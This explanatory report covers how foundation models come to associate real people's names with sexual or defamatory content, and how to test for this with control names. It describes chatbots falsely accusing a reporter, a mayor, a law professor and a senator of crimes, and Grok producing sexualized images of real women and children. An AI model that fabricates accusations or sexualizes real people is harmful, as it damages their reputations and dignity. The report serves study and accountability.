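# How AI models come to link a named real person with sexual or defamatory content, and how to test for it

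## What it means for a model to associate a name with something

Foundation models are large AI models that developers train on broad data, most of it from the web, and then adapt to many uses, such as answering questions or generating images. Because the web contains many people's names, these models can produce statements about those people or images of them. Some of this output demeans a real person by sexualizing them or by making false statements that damage their reputation, even when the user didn't ask for it.

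When a model produces demeaning content about a named person, people tend to say that it "associates" the name with the content. Strictly, an association is a statistical tie, stored in the model, that makes some content more likely when a given name appears. Not every demeaning output comes from such a tie. The difference matters in practice because taking down a web page doesn't remove a tie stored in the model, and the page stays online if only the model is changed.

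### How a language model learns from text

A language model assigns probabilities to text. Developers split the training text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. During training, the model receives a passage and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The training program compares these probabilities with the actual next token. After each large batch of comparisons, it adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model, to make the correct tokens slightly more probable. Over trillions of comparisons, the weights come to reflect the regularities of the text. To write, the model picks a token at random according to its probabilities, adds it to the passage and repeats.

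If "Marie Curie" and "radioactivity" often appear in the same document or passage of the training text, predicting that text well requires weights that make "radioactivity" more likely after "Marie Curie". The association is stored only in those weights, not in a record filed under her name. *From Parameters to Answers* (2026), a study of how models reach what they have learned, cites research that treats one type of layer in the network as an associative memory and has located and edited single facts there. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) contrasts language models with search engines, which keep an index that points to outside documents and let the operator delete an entry. A language model spreads information across its weights, with no link back to any document.

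### How names meet images

CLIP is a family of models that learns to give images and their captions similar embeddings. One half of CLIP turns an image into an embedding and the other half does the same for text. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the original on 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet. For each batch of N pairs, training raises the similarity between each image and its own caption and lowers it for the N² − N wrong pairings. A batch of 32,768 pairs has more than a billion wrong pairings.

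A model can learn to link names with faces from captions, without anyone labeling the faces. The search terms used to build CLIP's dataset included the titles of all Wikipedia articles above a certain search volume. Radford and colleagues (2021) found that the best CLIP model, which was not trained for face recognition, picked the right name for 59.2% of celebrity photographs when it had 100 names to choose from, and for 43.3% when it had 1,000. They expected later models to need fewer images per person. Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, tested names in text instead of photographs. They gave three current commercial models the names of 995 much-viewed public figures, and the models identified between 92.7% and 98.8% of them.

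CLIP by itself only compares. An image generator of the common "diffusion" type puts a text encoder such as CLIP's to work, in an order that *A-STAR* (2023) sets out:

1. The text encoder converts the prompt into embeddings.
2. The generator starts from random noise, in a compressed form of an image.
3. A denoising network removes some of the noise, step after step.
4. A decoder expands the result into a full picture.

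The text influences the image in the third step. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) introduced "cross-attention" layers for this purpose, which let the network use the prompt's embeddings to determine what to remove. *Attend-and-Excite* (2023) describes the same arrangement in Stable Diffusion, a widely used open generator.

Text encoders have since changed. *oboro* (2025) lists Stable Diffusion 1.5 and XL as CLIP-based, while Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 pair CLIP with T5, a model trained on text alone. The newest generators often use a general language model instead, according to *i1* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2026). A name can affect the image at two points. The encoder may give it an embedding close to certain other words, and the denoising network may have learned which pictures go with that embedding. Training captions are changing too. Zeng and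 colleagues had a model write a new caption for every training image, which would presumably remove any name that appeared only in the original web caption, unless the captioning model supplied it again.

### Person, property, value

Staufer represents an association as a person h, a property p and a value v, such as (Simone de Beauvoir, place of birth, Paris). The triple counts as an association if the model has learned it "with sufficient fidelity to be recoverable through inference", that is, by running the model. Staufer's triples are facts from the public database Wikidata, but a model can learn a false value in the same way. If enough training pages repeat a false claim, learning it improves the model's predictions of that text.

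The same idea works as a comparison of probabilities:

P(content given this name) against P(content given a control name)

A control name is a matched or invented name that replaces the real person's name while the rest of the text stays the same. It shows what the model produces when it has no information about the person named.

Odile Tarnbrook is an invented reporter whom nobody has ever accused of anything. A tester has a model complete the sentence "Odile Tarnbrook is best known for" 1,000 times, and 60 completions falsely mention fraud. When the tester replaces her name with invented control names, 2 in 1,000 do. For the triple (Odile Tarnbrook, known for, fraud), the probabilities are 0.060 and 0.002, so her name makes the false claim 30 times as likely. The tester then changes the opening to "Police arrested Odile Tarnbrook for". Now 200 in 1,000 completions falsely mention fraud,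 but 190 in 1,000 do with the control names, so the wording of the sentence accounts for almost all of these mentions.

A single try is also weak evidence. In this example, someone who gave the model the first opening once would have a 94% chance of seeing no mention of fraud. The ratio (30) measures how strongly the model associates the name with fraud, while the difference (5.8 percentage points) measures the additional share of readers who would see the false claim.

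Staufer's own score is a refined version of this ratio. It uses the negative log-likelihood, or NLL, a number that grows as a sentence becomes less probable for the model. His formula corrects for a generic subject ("This person") and for scrambled look-alikes of the name ("Enaj Doe" for "Jane Doe"). At the setting he chose, the generic subject cancels out of the algebra and leaves

score(h, v) = average NLL(look-alike, v) − NLL(h, v)

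When the name comes before the value in the sentence, this equals the logarithm of the probability ratio (with the look-alikes as control names) plus a constant, which is the same for every value and so does not affect the ranking. Staufer counts a fact as learned when a true value outranks all the false ones he tries.

A low figure does not prove that the model has stored no association. Wang and Song wrote short texts that gave no hint of a person's job (someone joins a choir, someone keeps a vegetable garden) and told the models to label only what the text supported. GPT-5.6 Luna filled in the public figure's real occupation in 17.0% of cases and never did so for unrelated invented names. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash never did so for either, although both had identified nearly all the same people when asked directly. Adding a one-sentence warning that the person might merely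 share a famous name reduced GPT-5.6 Luna's rate to zero. The warning kept the stored association out of the output without changing the model's weights, so any measured association depends on the prompt as well as the model.

### A name is not a person

A model receives a name as a string of characters. *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (2026), which examines how language models process first names, distinguishes this string from the people who have the name. A first name is statistically linked to gender or ethnicity across a population, but it determines nothing about any one person. Full names are ambiguous too. In *Personal Data Accuracy is a Blind Spot in LLM Privacy Research*, Magnussen and Böhme describe a model that gave the basketball player Michael Jordan's birthplace as that of the actor with the same name. They classify this as an error of identity, one of eight dimensions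 in their scheme of errors about people.

When Wang and Song altered a famous name by a single edit, the models still linked it to the famous person in 66.0% to 95.3% of cases, so a small change in spelling offers little protection. The models also treated between 5.1% and 19.9% of the unrelated invented names as belonging to a specific real person. A tester therefore needs several control names, because a model may link any one of them to a real person.

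Adding a detail such as a home town to a name narrows down who is meant. But Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues (2026) warn in *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits* that the detail can also steer the model toward a stereotype. They add that occupation, location or writing style can identify someone whose name is common. So what a model associates with a name can affect unrelated people who share it, and a person can be linked to content through clues other than their name.

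### Four sources of a demeaning output

*Stored knowledge* is what a model can produce from its weights alone. If thousands of web pages carried a false rumour about a singer before a model was trained, the model may repeat the rumour with search switched off, in a new conversation and in response to a neutrally worded prompt. It may also do this far more often for the singer's name than for control names.

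A *fabrication* is a statement that the model composed and that no source contains. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that ordinary training produces such errors even when the training text has none. For example, a model cannot work out one person's birthday from other people's. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the paper predicts that the model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong before any further training. Later training can teach a model to say "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that most benchmarks give that answer no credit and so reward guessing. In May 2025 they asked three chatbots, all without web search, for the title of Kalai's dissertation, and each gave a different wrong answer.

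Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku that leads the model to say it lacks the information. The circuit is on by default, and a signal for familiar names switches it off. That signal can fire when the model recognizes a name but holds nothing else about the person, and the model then makes something up. This would put people with a thin public record at more risk than either celebrities or complete unknowns. *Contrastive Projection* (2026), another study of model internals, found a matching difference in the content linked to names. Real names such as Tesla's were linked to facts, while invented names were linked only to fragments of the names themselves.

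However, the line between what a model has stored and what it generates is blurred. A model may have stored a link between a court reporter's name and the word "fraud" because she covered fraud trials. It may then use that link to generate the false claim that she committed fraud, even though it never stored that claim.

Many chatbots use *retrieval*, meaning they search the web when asked a question and add the results to the prompt, so a false claim may come from a retrieved page rather than from training. Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, reports that models often ignore supplied text that conflicts with what they learned in training. But *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites a 2024 result in which six models dropped a learned answer in over 60% of cases when a passage preceded the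 question, whether or not the passage was relevant. In Wang and Song's tests of October 2026, where a text stated an ordinary job for someone with a famous name, no model gave the famous person's occupation instead under the standard instructions. Searching may therefore hide an association learned in training, which returns when search is off.

*Material from the user* can be enough to produce sexual or defamatory content, even if the model has no stored association with the person's name. If a user uploads a photograph, the likeness comes from the photograph, so the image model doesn't need to link it to a name. A leading question can contain the false accusation that the answer then repeats. Wording can also draw out what a model has stored. When Wang and Song promised a bonus for definite answers, GPT-5.6 Luna's rate of unsupported occupations rose from 17.0% to 29.3%. Someone who makes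 a custom model by training a released model further on material about one person does create a stored association, but only in the altered copy, so a test of the original would not find it.

Only stored knowledge meets the definition of an association in the released model, because in the other cases the weights don't already link the name to the content. When the model fabricates the content entirely, the weights supply the general form of a biography or a crime report, and the model inserts the name into it. When the model draws on a retrieved page or a user's photograph, the content comes from outside the model.

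Staufer and colleagues distinguish four possible sources for what a model says about a person: a memorised record, an inference from clues, a combination of scattered identifiers, and a guess from population averages. They conclude that these are "indistinguishable from the output alone". Very specific facts are a partial exception. A guess at a full date of birth has less than a 1 in 35,000 chance of being right, so a correct date points to training data. The same reasoning doesn't work for an accusation of fraud, because such accusations are common enough for a model to produce one without having seen it made about that person.

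Accuracy is a poor guide too. Wang and Song's texts did not support 359 of the labels that GPT-5.6 Luna supplied, but 354 of those were true of the famous person, so a fact-checker would have passed them without noticing that they came from memory. Confidence does not help much either. Staufer and colleagues found that models gave stock answers, such as "+1" for a telephone number, with high confidence for people who do not exist.

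Chatbot memory settings can also cause confusion. Staufer and Morehouse (2026) note in *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* that the "memory" a user can view and delete holds details from past conversations, and that deleting it does not change what the model learned in training. A screenshot of one answer rarely includes any of the information an investigator needs to trace the answer to its source: the full prompt, any saved memory or retrieved pages, the model version, and results from repeated runs with control names.

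## Reported cases of false accusations and sexual images

Most of what the public knows about false accusations by chatbots comes from people who found one about themselves and spoke up. Four well-known cases ended without a reported court ruling. Martin Bernklau and Brian Hood had dealt with real crimes, but chatbots misstated their roles in them. Models invented the accusations against Jonathan Turley and Senator Marsha Blackburn.

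### The wrong part in a real crime

Bernklau covered trials at the district court in Tübingen, Germany, for decades. In August 2024 he typed his name and home town into Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot, to see how it presented his articles. Copilot falsely described him as a child abuser, an escapee from a psychiatric institution and a swindler of widows. Heise's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester* traces these descriptions to defendants in cases he had reported on. Copilot also gave out his address and telephone number. According to a German television report on the video platform alugha, he then asked whether he was really a convicted father. Copilot falsely confirmed this and added that it was unfortunate for someone with such a past to have a family.

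His opening request didn't mention crime, so the accusation came from Microsoft's system. Simon Thorne, a computing lecturer at Cardiff Metropolitan University, argues in Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024) that Bernklau's articles were presumably part of the training text, and that his byline appeared next to words about abuse, violence and fraud so often that these became the most probable words to follow his name. If Thorne is right, this is an association in the strict sense. German newspapers usually withhold defendants' names, so the reporter's may have been the only full name on many of those pages.

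But Copilot also searches the web. Bernd Korz, the founder of alugha, said in the television report that Copilot combines ChatGPT with results from Bing, Microsoft's search engine. The Decoder's *Microsoft's Copilot falsely accuses court reporter of crimes he covered* reports that after the story broke, Copilot's answer about Bernklau changed to repeat the news coverage, which suggests live search. Nieman Lab's article instead describes the new answer as an automatic response that Microsoft had built in. If Copilot was searching from the start, it may have retrieved Bernklau's court reports and confused the author with the accused while composing the answer. This could explain why one answer falsely presented him as a 54-year-old defendant and another as a 37-year-old one, since each could have drawn on a different trial report. Asking the same question with search switched off would have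 helped to separate the two explanations, but none of these reports includes that test.

Bernklau's criminal complaint failed because no human had written the statements. After a data protection official contacted Microsoft, the false answers stopped but returned within days. Microsoft later blocked his name.

Hood's case is easier to trace. He had been an executive at Note Printing Australia, a subsidiary of the country's central bank, and had exposed its bribery of foreign officials. By 2023 he was mayor of Hepburn Shire, near Melbourne. Prakash (2023) reported in *ChatGPT falsely accused a mayor of bribery* that members of the public had told Hood that ChatGPT falsely listed him among the guilty. Hood told The Courier, an Australian newspaper, that the answers ran to five or six paragraphs. He said some paragraphs gave entirely correct names, dates and places, but the answers then falsely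 stated that he had spent 30 months in jail.

In early 2023 ChatGPT did not yet search the web for ordinary users, so the correct paragraphs about the scandal had to come from the model's weights, except for any details the user typed. The model had apparently stored a true link between Hood's name and the bribery case but gave him the wrong role. One possible explanation, which nobody has tested for Hood, is that most people named in reports of a bribery trial are defendants, so a model that has stored the name and the trial but not how they are connected could present the person as a defendant.

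Users may have raised the subject of bribery themselves. Wilding's *Test case tanks* describes a question about Hood's role in the scandal. Even so, that question is neutral and has a true answer, and the model added the prison term.

Hood said that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, ignored his lawyers' first letter and later pointed to a disclaimer on its website. OpenAI then corrected the description of his role in the newer version of ChatGPT and made the older version return an error message when someone asked about his past. Hood dropped his planned lawsuit in early 2024, mainly because of the cost.

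### Invented accusations

In the spring of 2023, Eugene Volokh, an American law professor, asked ChatGPT whether sexual harassment by professors had been a problem at law schools and requested at least five examples with quotes from newspapers. According to the *Washington Post* report in the AI Incident Database, ChatGPT gave five examples, three of which appeared to be false and cited articles that did not exist. One of the three quoted a supposed 2018 *Post* article and falsely stated that a former student had accused Jonathan Turley of harassment on a class trip organized by Georgetown University's law school.

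In *Defamed by ChatGPT*, Turley (2023) replied that nobody had ever made such a claim, that the trip never took place, that he had never taught at Georgetown and that the *Post* had never published the article. ChatGPT was right that he is a professor, but he works at George Washington University, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT falsely accuses law prof of sexual harassment; is libel suit possible?*

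Volokh's request did much to cause the false accusation. It asked for a fixed number of accusations with supporting quotations, which a model without enough real examples could provide only by making some up. A well-known law professor's name would fit such a list even if the model had stored nothing bad about him.

Volokh also asked ChatGPT about misconduct and let it supply the names, whereas a test for an association starts with the name. A model could include Turley in one list of offenders out of fifty and still say nothing false when a user asks about him directly. Testing for an association would have required asking about Turley by name many times, and doing the same for other law professors.

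ChatGPT soon stopped naming Turley in response to the same prompt, but the false claim spread through search. The *Post* gave the prompt to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on the newer model GPT-4 and could search the web. Bing repeated the claim and cited, among other sources, an opinion piece in which Turley had denied it. His denial had put his name and the accusation on the same page. According to 404 Media, ChatGPT later failed altogether when users asked about Turley.

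Gemma is a family of small models that Google lets developers download and adapt. At a Senate hearing on October 29, 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn raised Gemma's false claims about the activist Robby Starbuck. The next day, she wrote to Google about a falsehood concerning herself (Blackburn, 2025). When asked, "Has Marsha Blackburn been accused of rape?", Gemma generated a false claim that a state trooper had accused her of non-consensual acts during a 1987 campaign for the Tennessee Senate. According to her letter, no such accusation or trooper existed, and the campaign took place in 1998. Gemma's answer included links to supposed news stories, which led to error pages or unrelated articles.

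Here the user's question already contained the accusation. The correct answer was no, but Gemma supplied an accuser, a setting and false sources. Axios' *Google responds to Sen. Blackburn in AI "hallucination" clash* (2025) quotes a reply from Karan Bhatia, Google's vice president of government affairs, who wrote that such errors are common to language models, that Gemma was never designed as a factual assistant and that problems arise when users "enter a misleading premise". He also suggested replacing the senator's name with a non-partisan one, or one from another political camp, to see the same error.

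Bhatia was proposing a name-swap test, which compares the model's answers with those for control names. This is the right test, but Axios reported no results from one. Until somebody runs it, the case cannot show whether Google's models single out conservatives, as Blackburn claims in her letter. Her examples are two conservatives, with no one to compare them to. If Gemma invents an offense for almost any politician's name put into that question, Blackburn's name contributed little to the false answer.

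The Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn reports in *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire* (2025) that Gemini, Google's main consumer model, fabricated nothing when asked the same question as Gemma. Blackburn takes this as proof that the harm is avoidable. The comparison does show that a leading question need not produce a false accusation, but Gemini is larger, was trained differently and can search the web, and any of these differences could explain the result. According to Android Authority (2025), Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models, but kept it available to developers through a programming interface.

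### Eight dimensions of error

Magnussen and Böhme classify errors about people by which part of the truth the output changes. They started with five dimensions and expanded to eight after discussions with experts. All the statements in the right-hand column are false.

| Dimension | What goes wrong | False statement |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | The model invents something about the person | A student accused Turley of harassment |
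| Role | The event is real, but the person had another part in it | Hood went to jail for bribery; Bernklau committed the crimes he covered |
| Relation | Two parties have a real connection, and the model changes it | A journalist who interviewed a rapper is his wife |
| Identity | The model confuses or merges people with similar names | One Senator Grundy served in both the 1830s and 1930 (there were two) |
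| Time | A date is wrong or the information is out of date | Nicola Sturgeon was Scotland's first minister in December 2024 |
| Location | The place is wrong | A resident of Cambridge, Massachusetts, lives in the United Kingdom |
| Context | Real words or events move to another setting | Bob Marley said in an interview what he only sang in a song |
| Inference | The model draws a conclusion that the evidence doesn't support | A woman is a mother (the model knew only that she was a woman) |

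Their paper does not include the Blackburn case. By their definitions, it is mainly an error of fact, and the wrong campaign year is also an error of time. Turley's supposed post at Georgetown is also an error of fact, not of relation, because they use "relation" only for connections that really exist in some other form. Their example of a relation error in a legal dispute is the case of the radio host Mark Walters, who had received an award from a foundation but was falsely described by ChatGPT as its treasurer.

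One output can contain several errors. Clyde Vanel, a member of the New York State Assembly, had called on another politician to resign over sexual harassment. A model falsely reported that Vanel himself was accused, a role error as in Bernklau's case, and also invented the claim that he had lost his committee assignments. Reporters, whistleblowers and critics seem especially prone to being the subject of role errors, because their work puts their names beside other people's offenses. Heise's article also includes lawyers and judges in this group.

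The scheme compares an output with the truth, so it does not identify where the error came from. Bernklau's case is a role error whether Copilot relied on its weights or misread a retrieved page. Magnussen and Böhme recommend distinguishing these causes in future tests by checking whether a model changes the information it receives or passes on an existing mistake. The kind of error does affect the remedy. Deleting an invented accusation removes no true information, whereas deleting the link between Hood and the bribery case would also remove the fact that he exposed it.

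### Sexual images that users asked for

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, produced the largest known wave of sexual images of real people. An early warning came in August 2025, when Jess Weatherbed, a reporter at *The Verge*, asked Grok for pictures of a famous singer at a festival. She turned one of them into a video with a preset labeled "spicy", and Grok undressed the singer in the clip although the written request had not mentioned nudity. The output was partly requested, because the reporter supplied the name and the preset called for something suggestive, but the preset did not specify how explicit the video should be. A single clip cannot show whether the singer's name made nudity more likely than another woman's name would have.

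From late December 2025, users of the social network X replied to photographs of women, and in some cases children, with instructions for Grok to put them in bikinis or underwear. Grok posted the altered pictures publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a sample of 20,000 images and estimated that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children. The *New York Times* estimated that 1.8 million of the 4.4 million images produced over nine days were sexualized images of women. The two estimates cover different dates and different groups of people, and neither shows how many real people were affected or what share of the images were made from real photographs.

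These incidents are strong evidence of what a widely available tool would do on request, but weak evidence that the model had linked particular names to sexual content, because the likenesses came from photographs that users supplied.

### People added to image models on purpose

In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) counted image models, rather than images, on Civitai and Hugging Face, two websites where people share such models. Many of the models there are variants, which users make by further training a released model, such as Stable Diffusion or Flux, on pictures they choose. The researchers collected the public information on every Civitai variant that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity". They then labeled 15,349 Stable Diffusion and Flux variants from both sites by hand, using names and descriptions. Finally, they read the sites' rules and examined how much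 effort it takes to make a variant. For ethical reasons, they generated no images.

They found 34,440 celebrity variants (34,439 in the paper's main table), which users had downloaded almost 15 million times since November 2022. About 80% were tagged LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original model's weights unchanged. Because an add-on can be trained from a few photographs on a high-end consumer computer, not all the targets were famous. One person tagged "Celebrity" had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

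Several tags pointed to sexual use. "Sexy" appeared on 4,998 variants, or 14.5%, and 2,975 had a tag for performers in pornography. Only 77 were tagged "nude" and 46 "nsfw" ("not safe for work"). The tags can overlap, so these counts can't be added together. They may overstate sexual use, because "sexy" may just describe a glamorous photograph and the performer tag describes a person's job. They may also understate it, because Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people, which gave uploaders a reason to omit tags that would reveal them. The word "porn" occurred 765 times in the variants' descriptions, but some of those descriptions asked users not to make pornography.

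The evidence about who was targeted is firmer. Of the roughly 2,000 variants depicting identifiable people that the researchers found by hand, 96% depicted women. Of the 100 most downloaded celebrity variants, 97 depicted women, one a man and two mixed groups. The release of Flux in August 2024 seems to have sped up the creation of such variants. By December, 44.3% of the new Flux add-ons in the Civitai sample were made to depict a real person.

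In *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, Wagner and Cetinic (2025) reached a similar count with a different method. They counted add-ons labeled "person of interest" in Civitai's data, rather than those that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity", and found 33,804, about 15% of all add-ons on the site. They then used three language models to identify the person each one depicted and kept only the cases with enough agreement, which left 8,243 different people. That number excludes anyone the models did not recognize, so private individuals are probably underrepresented.

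In each of these variants, someone deliberately added a person to a model. The link between that person's name and sexual content depends on the images the uploader chose, and it is not evidence that the original Stable Diffusion or Flux learned such a link in training.

Even when an original model produces a sexual picture of a named woman, her name may not be the main cause. Wagner and Cetinic gave Civitai's ten most downloaded standalone models the one-word prompts "woman" and "man", with identical settings. Most of the pictures of women were nude, while many of the men wore professional clothes. Two original Stable Diffusion models showed the same imbalance, but more weakly. The test was small, but its prompts contained no names, so the sexual content must have come from what the models had learned about women in general. Control names therefore have to match the real person's gender.

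Sexual content can also enter a variant unintentionally. Uploaders often use a program to label their training pictures, and many of these programs take their labels from Danbooru, an anime website with many sexually explicit tags. Wagner and Cetinic found Danbooru labels in 42.6% of the real-person models they examined. Many Danbooru labels, such as "red dress", are harmless, so this figure doesn't measure how often a sexual label was attached to a real person.

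Civitai has since banned models of real people. Copies that users had already downloaded still work, and Wagner and Cetinic cite an investigation that traced about 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face after the ban.

### Limits of case reports

Nobody knows how often chatbots make false accusations, because the reported cases don't show how many answers chatbots gave in total. If a chatbot answered ten million questions about people each day, and one answer in a million contained a false accusation, it would make about 3,650 false accusations a year, and the press might report only one. At one answer in 10,000, it would make 365,000, and the press might still report only one. The closest thing to a rate in these cases is Volokh's finding that three of five examples were false, but those examples came from a single prompt that required accusations.

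The reported cases are far from a random sample. Magnussen and Böhme searched three databases of AI incidents and the complaints of noyb, an Austrian privacy group, and found very few documented errors about people. In many of those, someone had already complained to a company or taken legal steps. A case becomes known only if a person discovers the false statement, can show that it is false and can get others to listen. The four people here were a journalist, a mayor, a law professor and a senator. If an employer read a chatbot's false statement about a job applicant and quietly rejected them, the applicant would probably never find out why.

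A lawsuit might bring out more evidence, such as the company's records of who received the false answer. Wilding says one obstacle Hood faced was proving that anyone beyond the first user had seen it. Bernklau's lawyer warned him that a suit would be very expensive and its outcome uncertain, according to an Australian broadcast on Dailymotion. The press coverage also contains mistakes. Nieman Lab's article says Walters won his suit against OpenAI, but Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) reports that the judge ruled for the company.

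Most of the original outputs can no longer be checked. A screenshot records one answer from a commercial service that has since changed, often because of the complaint. Anyone who asks about Hood or Bernklau today is testing the company's fix. Publicity also changes the evidence, because every article that corrects a false accusation repeats it alongside the person's name, and search engines and future training runs can pick up that pairing.

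Gemma is an exception because its weights are public. Anyone with an old copy could ask it the question about Blackburn a thousand times, then do the same with control names. Blackburn did not state in her letter which version or size of Gemma produced the answer, or with what settings, so a tester would have to try several combinations.

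## What training data contain about named people, and how frequency matters

Simon Thorne attributes the Bernklau case to the reporter's byline appearing too often near words about abuse and fraud in the training text. Anyone with that text could check this by counting how often they appear together, but Microsoft and OpenAI keep their training data private. Researchers instead count names in public datasets that other developers train on, or infer what the training data contained from a model's published list of tokens.

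### Counting a name and what stands beside it

The simplest way to count mentions of a person is to search the training text for their name as a string of characters. That also counts other people with the same name, and it misses mentions that use a nickname, a maiden name or another spelling. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) instead ran an entity linker over the training text of three families of open models. An entity linker is a program that decides which Wikipedia entry a mention refers to, so it can count all the forms of a person's name together or separately. It can't count people without a Wikipedia entry, which is most people.

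Researchers also have to decide how close two things must be to count as co-occurring. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) counts a fact only when a single sentence seems to express it, using lists of alternative names. This method would miss an accusation that refers to the person only as "him" in the paragraph after the name. *LMEnt* (2025) uses longer chunks of text and tracks pronouns and descriptions such as "the 47th president" as well as names. Its results suggest that how well a model learns the link between two parties depends partly on whether a chunk names both outright.

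Counting by whole documents has the opposite fault of linking names to unrelated text on the same page. *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows a Chinese news page from a public training set on which one gambling phrase appears 67 times, in spam above and below the news story. Anyone named in the story would be counted as co-occurring with gambling.

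A raw count of shared documents means little, because common words turn up beside everything. The usual remedy is to compare the count with what chance would give. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, do this with pointwise mutual information, or PMI, to find which topics go with which groups of people. For a name, the formula is

PMI(name, content) = log [ P(name and content) / (P(name) × P(content)) ]

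In an invented collection of a million documents, a woman's name appears in 2,000, sexual terms appear in 50,000, and both appear in 600. If the name and the terms occurred independently, about 2,000 × 50,000 / 1,000,000 = 100 documents would contain both. The actual number is six times that, so the pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the base-2 logarithm of 6, or about 2.6. A PMI of zero would mean no more overlap than expected by chance. Sexual terms appear in 30% of the documents with her name, compared with 5% of all documents.

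The factor of six may have little to do with her in particular. If she is an actress, and 25% of the documents that name comparable actresses also contain sexual terms, her rate is only 1.2 times theirs. PMI also doesn't depend on what is written about the person, so a campaigner against sexual abuse could score as high as a woman who is sexualized in the documents.

For rare names, a single page can produce a high ratio. If someone appears in two documents and one contains a sexual term, the observed overlap is 1 and the expected overlap is 0.1, so the ratio is 10. In a related measurement, Girrbach and colleagues excluded words that appeared fewer than 100 times. A similar rule for names would exclude most private individuals.

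### The early audits of LAION

In 2021, the nonprofit LAION released LAION-400M, a list of links to about 414 million images, each with the "alt text" that web pages supply for people who can't see the picture. The links came from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of the web. Stable Diffusion's developers trained it on images from later, larger LAION lists. Anyone could download these lists, so outsiders know them better than almost any other image data.

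In *Multimodal datasets*, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021) audited LAION-400M within weeks of its release. They searched the captions for three words that describe groups of people, then checked whether the caption or web address also contained any of seven terms they took as signs of pornography. At least one of these terms appeared in 34.1% of the matches for "Desi" (a word for South Asian people), 28.2% for "Latina" and 16.4% for "nun". These figures are high, but the check was crude. Two of the seven terms, "hot" and "adult", have many innocent uses, and if the check matched parts of words, it also counted "photo" and "hotel" because they contain "hot".

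The dataset came with labels from an NSFW classifier, a program that flags images as sexual or otherwise unsuitable. The classifier flagged only 164 of the 11,782 "Desi" matches that contained one of the seven terms. Birhane and her co-authors concluded that the labels were unreliable, although some of the disagreement could come from false positives in their own word check.

The audit found altured images of female celebrities among the pornographic results for innocuous searches, but it gives no count. It also tested the filter that LAION had used to choose its image-caption pairs, which kept a pair only if CLIP rated the similarity between image and caption at 0.3 or more. With Barack Obama's official portrait, a caption describing a former president scored below 0.3, while one that falsely called him an illegal president born in Kenya scored above it. The filter could therefore drop a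 true caption about a person and keep a false one. The researchers chose this example to make that point, so it doesn't show how often this happened.

Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *Into the LAION's Den*, compared LAION-400M with LAION-2B-en, an English collection of about two billion pairs. They ran a text classifier for hateful, targeted and aggressive speech on 3.2 million captions from the smaller collection and 12.8 million from the larger one. The flagged share rose from 0.298% to 0.344%, a relative increase of 15%. They report a more cautious increase of about 12%, which compares the bottom of the larger collection's confidence interval with the top of the smaller one's.

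They also found hateful captions attached to harmless pictures, which LAION's NSFW classifier let through because it checked only the image. A defamatory caption under an ordinary portrait would pass too. But their text classifier detects misogyny and racism, so the figure of about 0.3% doesn't measure sexual material or false statements about individuals. *SoUnD Framework* (2023) also studied groups rather than named individuals, by examining which terms co-occur with terms for queer identities in LAION-400M. It found that most of the identity terms appeared mainly with one another, while an older, often derogatory term for transgender people was strongly associated with sexual terms.

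### Newer audits of web data

LAION withdrew its largest collection, LAION-5B, in December 2023, after a researcher found child sexual abuse material in it, and published a version without the links to that material in August 2024. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) recounts this history and audits a successor, DataComp CommonPool, which contains 12.8 billion image-caption pairs. CommonPool's curators filtered it for sexual and toxic content before releasing it.

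Hong and colleagues downloaded a random 0.1% of the collection, or 12.8 million image-caption pairs. They searched the captions, and any text inside the images, for the names of some 48,000 living people with Wikipedia biographies in at least 15 languages. They found 45,829 of the names, in about 113,000 pairs. Donald Trump's name appeared more than twice as often as any other. The average was about 2.5 pairs per name found, which would be about 2,500 in the full collection. Because the counts are so uneven, most of the names must fall well below that average.

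The data also include private people. The researchers manually confirmed 142 pairs of a person's full name and a term for their sexual orientation, religion, race or ethnicity. Some described celebrities, while others seem to have come from people who had told a journalist about themselves for one article. Such details aren't demeaning, but they may be most of what the training data contain about a private person.

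Girrbach and colleagues re-examined LAION-400M with better tools. They detected nearly 200 million people in its images and used classifiers to label each person's apparent gender and ethnicity. Among images whose captions contained one of 63 crime-related words, the share of men was 57% higher than in the dataset as a whole, and the share of people labeled Middle Eastern was about three times as high. As in Bernklau's case, though, a person who appears alongside a crime word isn't necessarily the criminal, and may instead be, for example, a police officer.

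For each of 2,261 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor", they next calculated what share of the matching images showed women. They then measured how much more strongly a CLIP model trained on the same data associated the word with pictures of women than with pictures of men. A linear fit based on the share of women explained 57% to 71% of the variation in this measure across words, depending on the test images. For Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4, both from 2022, the same kind of fit explained 63% to 64% of the variation in how often the generated person was a woman.

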